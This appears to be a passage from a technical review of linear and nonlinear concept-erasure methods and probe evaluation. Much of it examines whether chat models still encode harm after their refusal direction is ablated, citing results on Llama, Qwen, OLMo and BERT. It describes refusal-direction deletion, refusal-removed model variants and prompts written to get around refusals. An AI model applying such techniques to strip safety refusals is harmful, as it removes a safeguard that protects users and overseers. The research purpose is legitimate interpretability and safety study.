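He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that after a perfect linear erasure, a probe trained to the optimum with the logistic loss gives every example in the fitting data the same score. Its AUC on those data is therefore exactly 0.5, even if another linear score would rank the classes well. Refitting with a method that optimises AUC directly, like the best of the three in Llorente-Saguer's comparison, would be a stricter test.

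### Three erasure procedures

Mean projection is the simplest method. Researchers average the activations of each class, subtract one average from the other, scale the result to length 1 and delete that direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* to replace methods that need many deletions. They note that outliers can distort the means, as the value 3 does in the example above, and offer a slower variant that uses a type of median.

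*Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction. The process stops after a set number of rounds or when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class. Multiplying the successive projections together accumulates rounding errors, so the implementation stores the deleted directions and calculates one projection that removes them all.

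Each round of INLP deletes a probe direction, which tends to leave some of the mean difference for the next round to remove. In the correlated example, the first round would reduce the AUC from 0.943 to 0.838. The second round would have to delete the only remaining dimension, along with all the other information in it. Mean projection reduces the AUC to 0.5 in one step and leaves one dimension intact.

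LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also removes a yes-or-no concept in one step, but changes the activations as little as possible. It first whitens them, which means rescaling and rotating them until every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. In the whitened space, it deletes the direction of the mean difference. Finally it undoes the whitening. With W for the whitening matrix, W⁺ for its inverse (or closest equivalent), P for the projection onto the directions to delete and μ for the overall mean, the formula is

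h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

The edit subtracts a multiple of the mean difference δ, and the best probe's weights w determine how much to subtract. An ordinary ablation uses the same direction to determine the amount and to subtract it. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other edit of this linear form makes the means equal with a smaller average squared change.

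In the correlated example, with equally many examples in each class, LEACE changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2.25. Mean projection changes them by 2.89 if it leaves the overall mean in place, and by 4.14 in its plain form. The variance within each class is originally 2. LEACE preserves 1.0 of it, and mean projection preserves only 0.36.

He and colleagues note that linear models make identical predictions after any eraser that removes the same direction, provided the models are retrained to the optimum with no penalty on the weights. Mean projection and LEACE both remove δ, so a probe refitted this way has the same ΔAUC after either one, whichever concept it detects. The behaviour score can differ between them, because the language model's later layers are not refitted.

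### What else the procedures damage

| Procedure | Dimensions deleted for a yes-or-no concept | Equal means on the fitting data | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 1 | Yes | Changes the activations more than necessary |
| INLP | One per round, often dozens | Only after enough rounds | Deletes much that is unrelated to the concept |
| LEACE | 1 | Yes | Smallest average change of any linear edit |

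The difference between INLP and LEACE is large in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT's activations, using 18 categories such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the k − 1 that the theorem requires. A drop in behaviour after deleting 360 dimensions could have many causes, and the two methods suggest different answers about which BERT layers depend on parts of speech.

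Haghighatkhah and colleagues found a similar problem when removing gender from word vectors. On some measures of bias, 35 rounds of INLP did better than mean projection. The extra rounds probably helped because they deleted more dimensions, whether or not those dimensions contained subtler traces of gender. Most of the effect came after linear probes had already failed, and deleting random dimensions after mean projection, or after the first 8 rounds of INLP, worked about as well.

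Even a small edit can affect correlated concepts. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. The accuracy of a frozen profession classifier fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, while the typical gap between men and women in how often it identified the right profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased data, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap widened to 0.158. The erasure had left some difference between men and women within each profession, and the new classifier used it.

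After a concept is erased at one layer, later layers can compute it again from other token positions. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erase it at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit the first eraser, run the erased activations through the next layer, fit the second eraser to the result, and continue through the remaining layers. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited model may fail because each erasure changes the activations that the next eraser receives.

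### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal erasure would remove all of the target concept and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score interventions on both criteria. Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changes a probe's readout of the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changes another probe's readout of a different concept. The overall reliability score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

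They tested this on BERT with subject–verb agreement. The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, such as "boy", and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb, such as "keys". They trained the scoring probes on different sentences from those used for the interventions, and balanced the sentences so that the two numbers were independent. The completeness of a removal is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability a scoring probe gives to singular. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

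The table shows results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. RLACE removes directions by alternating between training a probe and adjusting the deletion so that the probe fails. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. FGSM uses the gradient of a small neural network to move each activation toward the opposite grammatical number.

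| Intervention | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |
| AlterRep | Reversal | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Reversal | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |

A completeness of 0.331 means that after INLP the scoring probe still gave one of the two options, singular or plural, a probability of about 83 percent on average. This doesn't show that the removal failed, because the scoring probes were frozen, and a frozen probe can assign a high probability to the wrong option. If it gave "singular" a probability of 95 percent for every sentence, completeness would be only 0.1, although its outputs would carry no information about number.

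Canby and colleagues chose frozen probes because the rest of BERT is frozen too, so what matters, they argue, is whether it can still read the concept without retraining. They also acknowledge a problem that may explain why both removal methods scored low. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so removing number produces activations unlike any the probes have seen, whereas reversing it produces activations like those of an ordinary sentence with the other number. The scores are therefore good evidence that removal has a less clean effect than reversal on components already trained to read the concept, but they don't show much about how much information is left. The study did not test LEACE.

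### Information that linear probes cannot read

Information about the concept can remain even when a refitted linear probe performs at chance. Suppose singular nouns all have the value 0 on some coordinate, while half of the plural nouns have the value −1 and half have the value 1. The class means are equal and the values are symmetric, so a linear probe on this coordinate has an AUC of 0.5, but a probe that first squares the value separates the classes perfectly.

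The gap between linear and nonlinear probes can be large in real data. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of face photographs. On the data used to fit the eraser, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On new photographs, where the guarantee holds only approximately, linear probes had average AUCs between 0.538 and 0.554, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

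How much this matters for a language model depends on how its later layers read the concept. Belrose and colleagues argue that linear erasure might be enough because networks seem to store many features linearly. Results from Canby and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. In layers 1 to 9 of BERT, the interventions based on neural-network probes were the most reliable, and the linear AlterRep was ahead only in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers, but this result covers only one property in one model, so it is weak support for a general rule.

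Two erasers from 2026 target nonlinear information. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) extends the idea behind INLP to neural network probes. Its strongest version begins with LEACE and then removes the largest differences between the covariances of the two classes, which would deal with the −1 and 1 example above. It then trains a small neural network to detect the concept and moves each activation so as to weaken the network's prediction. It moves activations only along directions in which similar, unedited activations naturally vary, and it caps the length of each step. Every eight rounds, it trains a new network on the edited activations, because a new probe can find information that the old one missed.

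Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings, 39 of which used text and covered 13 language models. They report less leakage than the strongest earlier eraser for the same damage to other concepts. But the method has not been proven to remove the information completely. They judged it by how poorly neural networks trained afterward could recover the information, and a different kind of probe might recover more.

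Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) offer a proof, under strong assumptions, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to compress an activation into a code and a second to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's label. Training penalises rebuilding errors and any statistical dependence between the code and the label. If the code is fully independent of the label, no probe of any kind can read the concept from it. If the rebuilding is also perfect, the code has kept all the other information in the activation.

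The proof covers this ideal outcome, which real training on a finite sample may not reach. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of all other content. Gender and profession are not independent in biographies, for example, so removing every clue to gender would also remove some information about profession. In simulations, Simai and colleagues found that small violations of this assumption did only a little harm.

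Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the concept like an encrypted message, which no practical probe could decode and no erasure method could locate. An AUC at chance therefore applies only to the class of probes tested, and a report should name that class.

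### Information that remains within groups

Erasure can also fail in a way that a score over the whole dataset doesn't show. A study by He and colleagues demonstrated this with chest X-rays, using embeddings (vectors that summarise an input) from image models rather than activations from a language model. They aimed to erase whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment, while keeping the embeddings useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are closely linked in the data, where 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung.

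After LEACE, the embeddings passed two standard audits. A linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new images, the better of a linear probe and a small neural network reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. The embeddings seemed to reveal nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis implied.

He and colleagues then compared only patients with the same diagnosis. For a probe that also received the diagnosis, the AUC for the tube fell from 0.870 before the erasure to 0.771 after it (95 percent interval 0.744 to 0.797), so LEACE removed just over a quarter of the advantage over chance. Much of the remaining information was nonlinear, since a linear probe had an AUC of 0.606.

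The linear part follows necessarily from equal means. Suppose 80 percent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 percent of those without, and a linear score is 1 point higher for a collapsed lung in both groups. The diagnosis then raises the average score by 0.8 in patients with a tube and by 0.2 in the others. Because the erasure has made the two averages equal, patients with a tube must score 0.6 lower than patients without one who have the same diagnosis. If the scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the reversed score separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.921 within each diagnosis, but 0.446 over all patients together.

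He and colleagues prove that, in general, if the two labels are associated, any linear edit that equalises the means both overall and within each diagnosis also prevents linear scores from detecting the diagnosis. The same conflict arises for a perfect nonlinear eraser. They therefore propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. This version hardly changed the main leakage figure (0.767), but it lowered the AUC of the linear probe for collapsed lungs by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 under ordinary LEACE.

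The medical result rests on one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The face photographs covered 85 pairs of attributes and showed the same pattern, with average AUCs within groups between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE. The algebra applies to any vectors, including a language model's activations, but the size of the effect there could be very different. Harmful prompts, for instance, cluster in certain topics. After harmfulness is erased, a linear probe could have an AUC near 0.5 over all prompts and still separate harmful from benign prompts about the same topic. Researchers would see this in ΔAUC only if they also calculated it for each topic.

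## Does a model still recognise harm after it stops refusing?

Refusal is the most studied case of a behaviour that disappears while a probe's score stays high. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that chat models' refusals depend largely on a single direction in their activations. Other researchers have since studied what remains in models that no longer refuse.

Saying that a model "still recognises harm" after it stops refusing can mean that a probe separates harmful prompts from benign ones, or that the model answers correctly when asked whether a request could cause harm. Most of the measurements use probes, and a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly.

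### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Standard test prompts make harm and refusal hard to tell apart. A chat model refuses almost all the harmful prompts and answers almost all the benign ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" apply to nearly the same examples. A probe trained to predict one label will also predict the other.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by collecting harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy. They tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

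The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input. The second position comes slightly later because the chat template adds closing tokens after the instruction. The model has processed the full instruction by both positions, so either could carry information about all of it.

At each position, they averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and of accepted harmless ones. They then scored each exception h by which average it resembled more:

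s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness. Harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer, on average, to the harmful ones it refused, and harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the harmless ones it accepted. At the last token of the input, the exceptions grouped instead by whether the model refused them, although in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers.

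These averages hide a lot of variation. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that labels an instruction harmful if the score s at its last token, averaged over layers, is above zero. It caught 94 percent of the harmful instructions that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59 percent for Llama 3 and 55 percent for Qwen2. A badly placed cut-off may explain some of the misses, but the models may also have accepted some of these instructions because their activations did not mark them as harmful.

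Prompts written to get around refusals also gave mixed results. Some lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high, while persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered both. A model's compliance with a harmful request therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the model has an internal sign that the request is harmful.

### Reply inversion

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two positions hold different information. They took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the input. They then steered the model by adding each direction to its activations as it processed harmless instructions.

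Both directions made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 percent with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The fact that both directions cause refusals doesn't distinguish them, since both could be estimates of the same thing. Their cosine similarity was low, about 0.1 in Llama 2, but that doesn't show that they have different functions either.

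The researchers designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each instruction they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, the correct answer is "No", which also resembles the start of a refusal. A direction that makes the model treat the instruction as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes refusal more likely should leave it as "No".

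| Direction added | Effect on a plain harmless request | Effect when the question about harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model complies | The model answers "No" |
| Harmfulness | More refusals | More answers of "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals | The answer mostly stays "No" |

In the reverse intervention, the researchers subtracted the harmfulness direction from harmful instructions, and the model's answer changed from "Certainly" to "No".

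Reply inversion is stronger evidence of separate encodings than a probe score, because it changes the model's own answers. A harm probe with an AUC near 1 may be detecting a difference that the model never uses, and a refusal probe may be detecting the same one. The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse a plain request but say "Certainly" when the inversion question follows the request. A direction that only promoted refusals or negative words couldn't do both. General damage to the activations is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have to produce the response that suits a harmful request in both settings.

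The evidence is weaker for subtracting the refusal direction, the condition that most resembles a model without refusals. When this direction was subtracted from harmful instructions, the model still answered "Certainly", which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign that it still judged the instructions harmful. But the same subtraction tended to produce "Certainly" for harmless instructions too, so it may simply push the model toward saying yes.

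The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all the input tokens because it had almost no effect otherwise. They report results on this task only for Qwen2 and Llama 3, and they had to adapt the question to each model because a model sometimes ignored it and responded to the original instruction. They describe the paper as an "existence proof" that harmfulness is separable from refusal, not a full account of how models encode either.

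Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in the later paper *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered two other models along a harm direction and counted how many of their judgements flipped. Steering flipped 33 percent of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a rerun on Llama that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal size, the harm direction flipped no judgements and pushed the replies toward "safe". The causal evidence is therefore better for Qwen models than for Llama models.

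A model may represent different types of harm separately. Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction for each category of risk and tested these directions in Qwen2 on instructions involving hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting that category's own direction changed the model's answer to "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for 32 percent of the instructions, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52 percent. The refusal directions differed much less between categories. If harm has several directions, an ablation could hide one type of harm from a probe and leave the others readable, which is another reason to calculate ΔAUC separately for each topic.

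### Models with and without refusal

The 12 small models in Llorente-Saguer's study come from four families, with three versions of each. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The third is a published variant of the instruction-tuned version whose refusals other developers had removed. The table gives the AUC of a harm probe fitted separately to each version, using activations pooled over the prompt.

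| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed | Change when refusal is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 | +0.003 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 | −0.001 |

Llorente-Saguer describes the versions with and without refusal as matching within 0.003 AUC, which is true on average, but the difference was 0.007 in Qwen2.5 and 0.005 in Qwen3.5. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the Qwen2.5 probe detected 83 percent of harmful prompts before refusal was removed and 72 percent after, although the intervals overlap widely.

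These scores come from a separate probe fitted to each version, but a frozen probe did about as well. When Llorente-Saguer applied a harm direction from an instruction-tuned model to the version without refusal, the AUC was at most 0.003 lower than with that version's own direction. A monitor built before the change would therefore still rank prompts well after it. Similarly, after Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction was almost the same as before.

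Probes scored almost as well on the base models, which have had no safety training, as on the other models. The average AUC was 0.981 for the base models, 0.984 for the instruction-tuned models and just under 0.982 for those without refusal. The scores could therefore have been the same even if safety training had taught the models nothing new about harm, so they are weak evidence that the models without refusal kept an ability to recognise harm that came from safety training.

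The base models may still have learned a real concept of harm from text. The harm probes had average AUCs of 0.975 or higher even against XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, so they were not simply detecting alarming words. Each prompt's predictability under the model also explained little, with AUCs between 0.515 and 0.667. But a random direction scored between 0.542 and 0.741 if its sign was chosen afterward to fit the data, so the harmful and benign prompts evidently differ in many ways besides harm. The OLMo post described earlier is another reason for caution, because its harm probes scored very highly near initialization.

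Evidence from OLMo-3, a newer OLMo model, suggests that refusal develops later in training than the knowledge it might draw on. Reblitz-Richardson followed the model through 25 stages of training and found that its directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining. But the finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction computed from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests in the base model. This is only indirect evidence about the harm probes, because moral content is not the same as harm. Still, it would make sense for information from pretraining to outlast a behaviour that developers added later and others then removed.

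### The same deletion at two sites

Comparing whole models doesn't show where in the activations the information about harm remains, so Llorente-Saguer also deleted the refusal direction from the saved activations of the four instruction-tuned models and refitted the harm probe. The direction came from the last token of the input, with the chat template in place. Llorente-Saguer tested the deletion at that token and on activations pooled over the prompt by taking each coordinate's highest value across all tokens.

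| Model | Last token | Pooled, with template | Pooled, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.991 → 0.719 | 0.929 → 0.949 | 0.968 → 0.969 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.988 → 0.802 | 0.990 → 0.991 | 0.982 → 0.982 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.999 → 0.601 | 0.996 → 0.997 | 0.981 → 0.982 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.994 → 0.729 | 0.996 → 0.997 | 0.991 → 0.981 |

AUC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last token but changed by at most 0.02 in the pooled activations, where the largest change was the rise in Qwen2.5 discussed earlier. The paper also reports different last-token AUCs for two models, 0.813 for Llama-3.2 and 0.788 for Gemma-3, from what appears to be the same test. With those values, the losses would range from 0.19 to 0.27, still far larger than any loss in the pooled activations.

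Judged by the pooled scores alone, the concept of harm appears to have survived the deletion, but the last-token scores suggest that the deletion removed much of it. A claim that the concept survived is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the concept was measured.

The geometry from the previous section explains the contrast. At the last token, the refusal direction is the difference between the class means, so deleting it is a mean projection. In the pooled activations, deleting the refusal direction had little effect on the difference between the classes, which kept at least 99 percent of its length without the template and 89 to 98 percent with it. Even a reduction to 89 percent would lower an AUC of 0.990 only to about 0.981 if the noise were equal in every direction, so high pooled scores are expected after the deletion.

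In a separate test on prompts without the template, Llorente-Saguer deleted the pooled activations' own mean difference, and the refitted AUC fell to between 0.516 and 0.680. The test could therefore detect a loss at this type of site, which makes the result for the refusal direction more informative.

The sites differ in how many dimensions effectively carry the variation between prompts, which may also contribute. Reblitz-Richardson measured this number in three larger models. At the last token before the reply, it was about 15 in OLMo-3, 9 in Qwen2.5 and 10 in Llama-3.1, compared with more than 30 at the tokens of the prompt. When so few dimensions carry most of the variation, deleting a single direction can remove a larger share of what distinguishes the prompts.

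The drop in AUC at the last token may reflect lost information about refusal rather than harm. The test labelled prompts as harmful or benign, but an instruction-tuned model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most benign ones. If the last token mainly encodes the decision to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues argue, a harm probe there would partly detect refusal, and its AUC could collapse because the deletion removed the signs of refusal. Scoring the probe on harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses would help distinguish these explanations.

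Llorente-Saguer pooled the activations and then deleted the direction, whereas deleting it from a running model changes each token's activations before pooling. The order matters because the pooling takes a maximum, which is not a linear operation. Suppose two tokens have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the deleted direction is (0.71, 0.71). Pooling first gives (2, 2), which the deletion reduces to (0, 0). Deleting first gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which pool to (1, 1). So the pooled test shows that a direction from one site overlaps little with the harm signal at another, but it doesn't predict exactly what a probe would find in a model that ran with the deletion.

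### Measuring behaviour as well

Llorente-Saguer compared probe scores but not refusal rates. Reblitz-Richardson measured both, before and after deleting a refusal direction from three chat models. The probe had to separate morally loaded text from neutral text. The study also tested the models' moral judgement on 48 forced-choice scenarios.

| Model | Refusal rate on harmful requests | Probe accuracy for moral content | Correct moral judgements out of 48 |
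|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 42 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 36 → 29 |

OLMo-3 is the clearest case of a behaviour disappearing with little effect on related abilities. It stopped refusing altogether, but its moral judgement changed by only two scenarios. On another set of requests, its refusal rate fell from 0.25 to 0 and its judgement accuracy from 0.75 to 0.73. The small change in Qwen2.5's judgement was also within the range that random deletions produced.

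Llama-3.1, by contrast, got seven fewer scenarios right after the refusal direction was deleted, though it still refused nearly half the harmful requests. General damage doesn't explain the loss, because accuracy was about 0.747 after deleting random directions of the same size, compared with 0.604 after deleting the refusal direction. A weaker version of the same edit lowered judgement accuracy by 0.083 while the refusal rate stayed at 0.90. In this model, the deleted direction evidently mattered to moral judgement as well as refusal, and the probe did not detect this.

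The probe could hardly have detected damage to the model's representation of moral content, because its accuracy started at the ceiling. In Reblitz-Richardson's record of OLMo-3's training, fine-tuning rotated the model's moral directions by about 40 degrees, but probe accuracy was 100 percent at all 25 stages because a refitted probe follows the rotation. Probe accuracy therefore supports the claim that moral and neutral text remained easy to separate, but not that the model's representation of moral content was unharmed.

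The behavioural results also depend on how researchers delete a direction. When Reblitz-Richardson applied a different form of deletion to the same direction in OLMo-3, refusals on 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly accepted 17, while deleting random directions changed none of its decisions. A probe score from one form of deletion shouldn't be paired with a refusal rate from another, even if both studies "removed the refusal direction".

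The refusal direction may not exist in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose deletion changed more than 4 percent of refusals without making the output incoherent. The 2024 result, and comparisons that depend on it, may therefore not hold for newer reasoning models.

### Is moral content the right concept?

Even a probe that scored below the ceiling might have been testing for moral content rather than harm. One of Reblitz-Richardson's example pairs contrasts a sentence about a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist with one about a driver who slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light to change. Only the first has moral content, and neither describes anything harmful. A model could separate such sentences perfectly without being able to tell a request for help with embezzlement from one for help with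 bookkeeping.

Harm and morality also seem to lie along mostly different directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that about 85 percent of the harm direction lay outside the moral directions in several reasoning models, although the overlap was larger in OLMo-3. Only a tenth of the length of OLMo-3's refusal direction lay within the space spanned by three moral directions. By the formula for δ', deleting the refusal direction would shorten a difference within that space by at most half a percent. A probe for moral content was therefore very unlikely to perform much worse, regardless of what the deletion did to the model's representation of harm.

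One experiment gives a more direct reason to doubt that OLMo-3's refusals rely on moral content in general. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests and copied parts of the activations from one request into the model's run on the other. Copying only the 16 directions that best captured moral content reproduced 66 percent of the full effect on an internal measure of moral judgement, but only 24 percent of the effect on an internal measure of refusal (95 percent interval 13 to 41). In Llama-3.1, the figures in a similar test were 79 percent for judgement and 85 percent for refusal.

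Removing refusal weakened Llama-3.1's moral judgement somewhat but barely affected OLMo-3's. This may be because refusal in Llama-3.1 draws on broad moral content. If so, its refusal direction may carry some of that content, and deleting the direction would do more damage. This explanation is tentative because the OLMo-3 result rests on 42 pairs, and the interval for a closely related difference between judgement and refusal included zero. The models also differ in their training and tokenizers, among other things, so the comparison can't isolate what their refusals depend on.

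The closest measure of whether a model still recognises harm would be its judgement of particular requests. Researchers could ask the same model the reply-inversion question before and after it stops refusing, and reverse the meanings of "Certainly" and "No" in half the trials. A model that had only become more inclined to say yes would get about half its answers wrong. If the model still separated harmful from harmless requests under both versions, that would be evidence of recognition that doesn't depend on a probe.

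## Does a high score after ablation show that the model uses the concept?

Suppose a model stops refusing after an ablation, and a refitted harm probe still has an AUC near 1. The information is still readable, but the model may use it for other purposes, may have used only a copy that the ablation removed, or may never have used it.

### Three explanations for the same pair of scores

Imagine an activation with two coordinates. Researchers delete the second one, refusals stop, and a refitted probe reads harm from the first.

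The model may encode the concept and the behaviour separately. In that case the first coordinate records whether the request is harmful, and the second records whether the model is about to refuse. Other parts of the model can still use the first coordinate, for example to answer a question about harm.

Alternatively, the model may hold a second copy of the concept, as in Jiang's example of a fact stored twice. If refusal depends only on the deleted copy, the probe detects the remaining copy, which the model did not use to refuse.

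It is also possible that the model does not use the surviving encoding. A probe could find the information because it came in with the text, even if no later computation depends on it.

On ordinary test prompts, where the model refuses every harmful request and no others, the activations are (1, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for benign ones in all three cases. The AUC is 1 before and after the deletion, and the refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 100 percent to 0. Testing more prompts of the same kind won't distinguish the explanations, but two other tests can help.

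One test uses prompts where harm and refusal don't coincide, such as harmless requests that the model declines for some other reason. Researchers check whether the deleted component follows harm or refusal on these prompts. In the other test, they reverse the surviving encoding, so that harmful requests look benign and benign ones look harmful, and then ask the model about harm.

| Explanation | What the deleted component follows | Effect of reversing the surviving encoding |
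|---|---|---|
| Separate encodings | Refusal | Answers about harm change |
| Second copy | Harm | Answers about harm may change, if something else uses this copy |
| Unused encoding | Refusal, or something else | No output changes |

For refusal, Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion results favour separate encodings, at least in some of the models they tested. Real models could still combine the three arrangements. For example, a model might contain several copies of the harm concept but use only one.

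A result of "no output changes" is the hardest to interpret, because the edit may have missed the copy that the model uses.

### Second copies in BERT

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues found signs of such copies in BERT (*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, 2022). They split each activation of 768 numbers in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information) for the halves and 2.7 for the whole activation. If the halves held different information, the total would be about 4.8, so most of the information seems to be in both. The estimates are lower bounds, so the exact overlap is uncertain, but two fine-tuned versions of BERT showed the same pattern.

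If a probe reads one copy of the syntactic information and the model uses another, editing only the copy the probe reads leaves the model's output unchanged, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the model ignores syntax. Tucker and colleagues therefore trained "dropout probes", hiding a random part of the activation at each training step so that the probe had to learn to use every copy. They then adjusted the activation until the probe detected a different sentence structure.

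They tried this on sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". The missing verb is "was" if only the dog is tall, and "were" if "the girl and the dog" is its subject. When they edited activations with an ordinary depth probe, BERT's choice of verb hardly changed. The effect was much larger with a dropout probe, which ignored 40 percent of its inputs during training. Those edits made BERT favour the verb that matched the structure they targeted, whether singular or plural, which general damage would not explain. Using dropout probes, they also found that some fine-tuned models used syntax, although earlier work with ordinary probes had found no sign of this in a question-answering model.

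The same kind of probe would suit the reversal test in the table above. But because it uses every trace of a concept, researchers who rely on it will also edit traces that the model never uses, along with anything correlated with them, which makes the edits larger and less specific.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP, which deletes one probe direction after another, to erase a property from BERT's activations. They stopped when a new probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on the original activations.

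The design has two controls. If the first, a random control, lowers accuracy as much as the erasure does, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. In the second, the researchers restore the missing information by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each altered activation, then retrain the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label can explain the drop in accuracy.

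The table shows results for words that BERT could see. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94 percent. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
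| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase starts with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, but erasing this information did not make word prediction worse. This is close to a pure example of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between the probe's accuracy and how much erasing the property harmed word prediction.

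"Unused" here means unused for one task at one place in the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them at the end. When they hid the words, so that BERT had to predict them from context, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while random deletion lowered it only to 57.3. The effect is small, but it is in the opposite direction from the result for visible words.

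Erasing grammatical relations caused the largest drop in the table, 87 points, but the random control, which deleted 738 random directions out of 768, caused a drop of 82 points. Most of the loss may have come from removing almost all of the activation.

### What changes with a more precise eraser

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Besides INLP, they used mean projection and LEACE, which remove at most one direction per label. Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after the erasure, then after the matching random deletion. The starting accuracy was again 94.1 percent.

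| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
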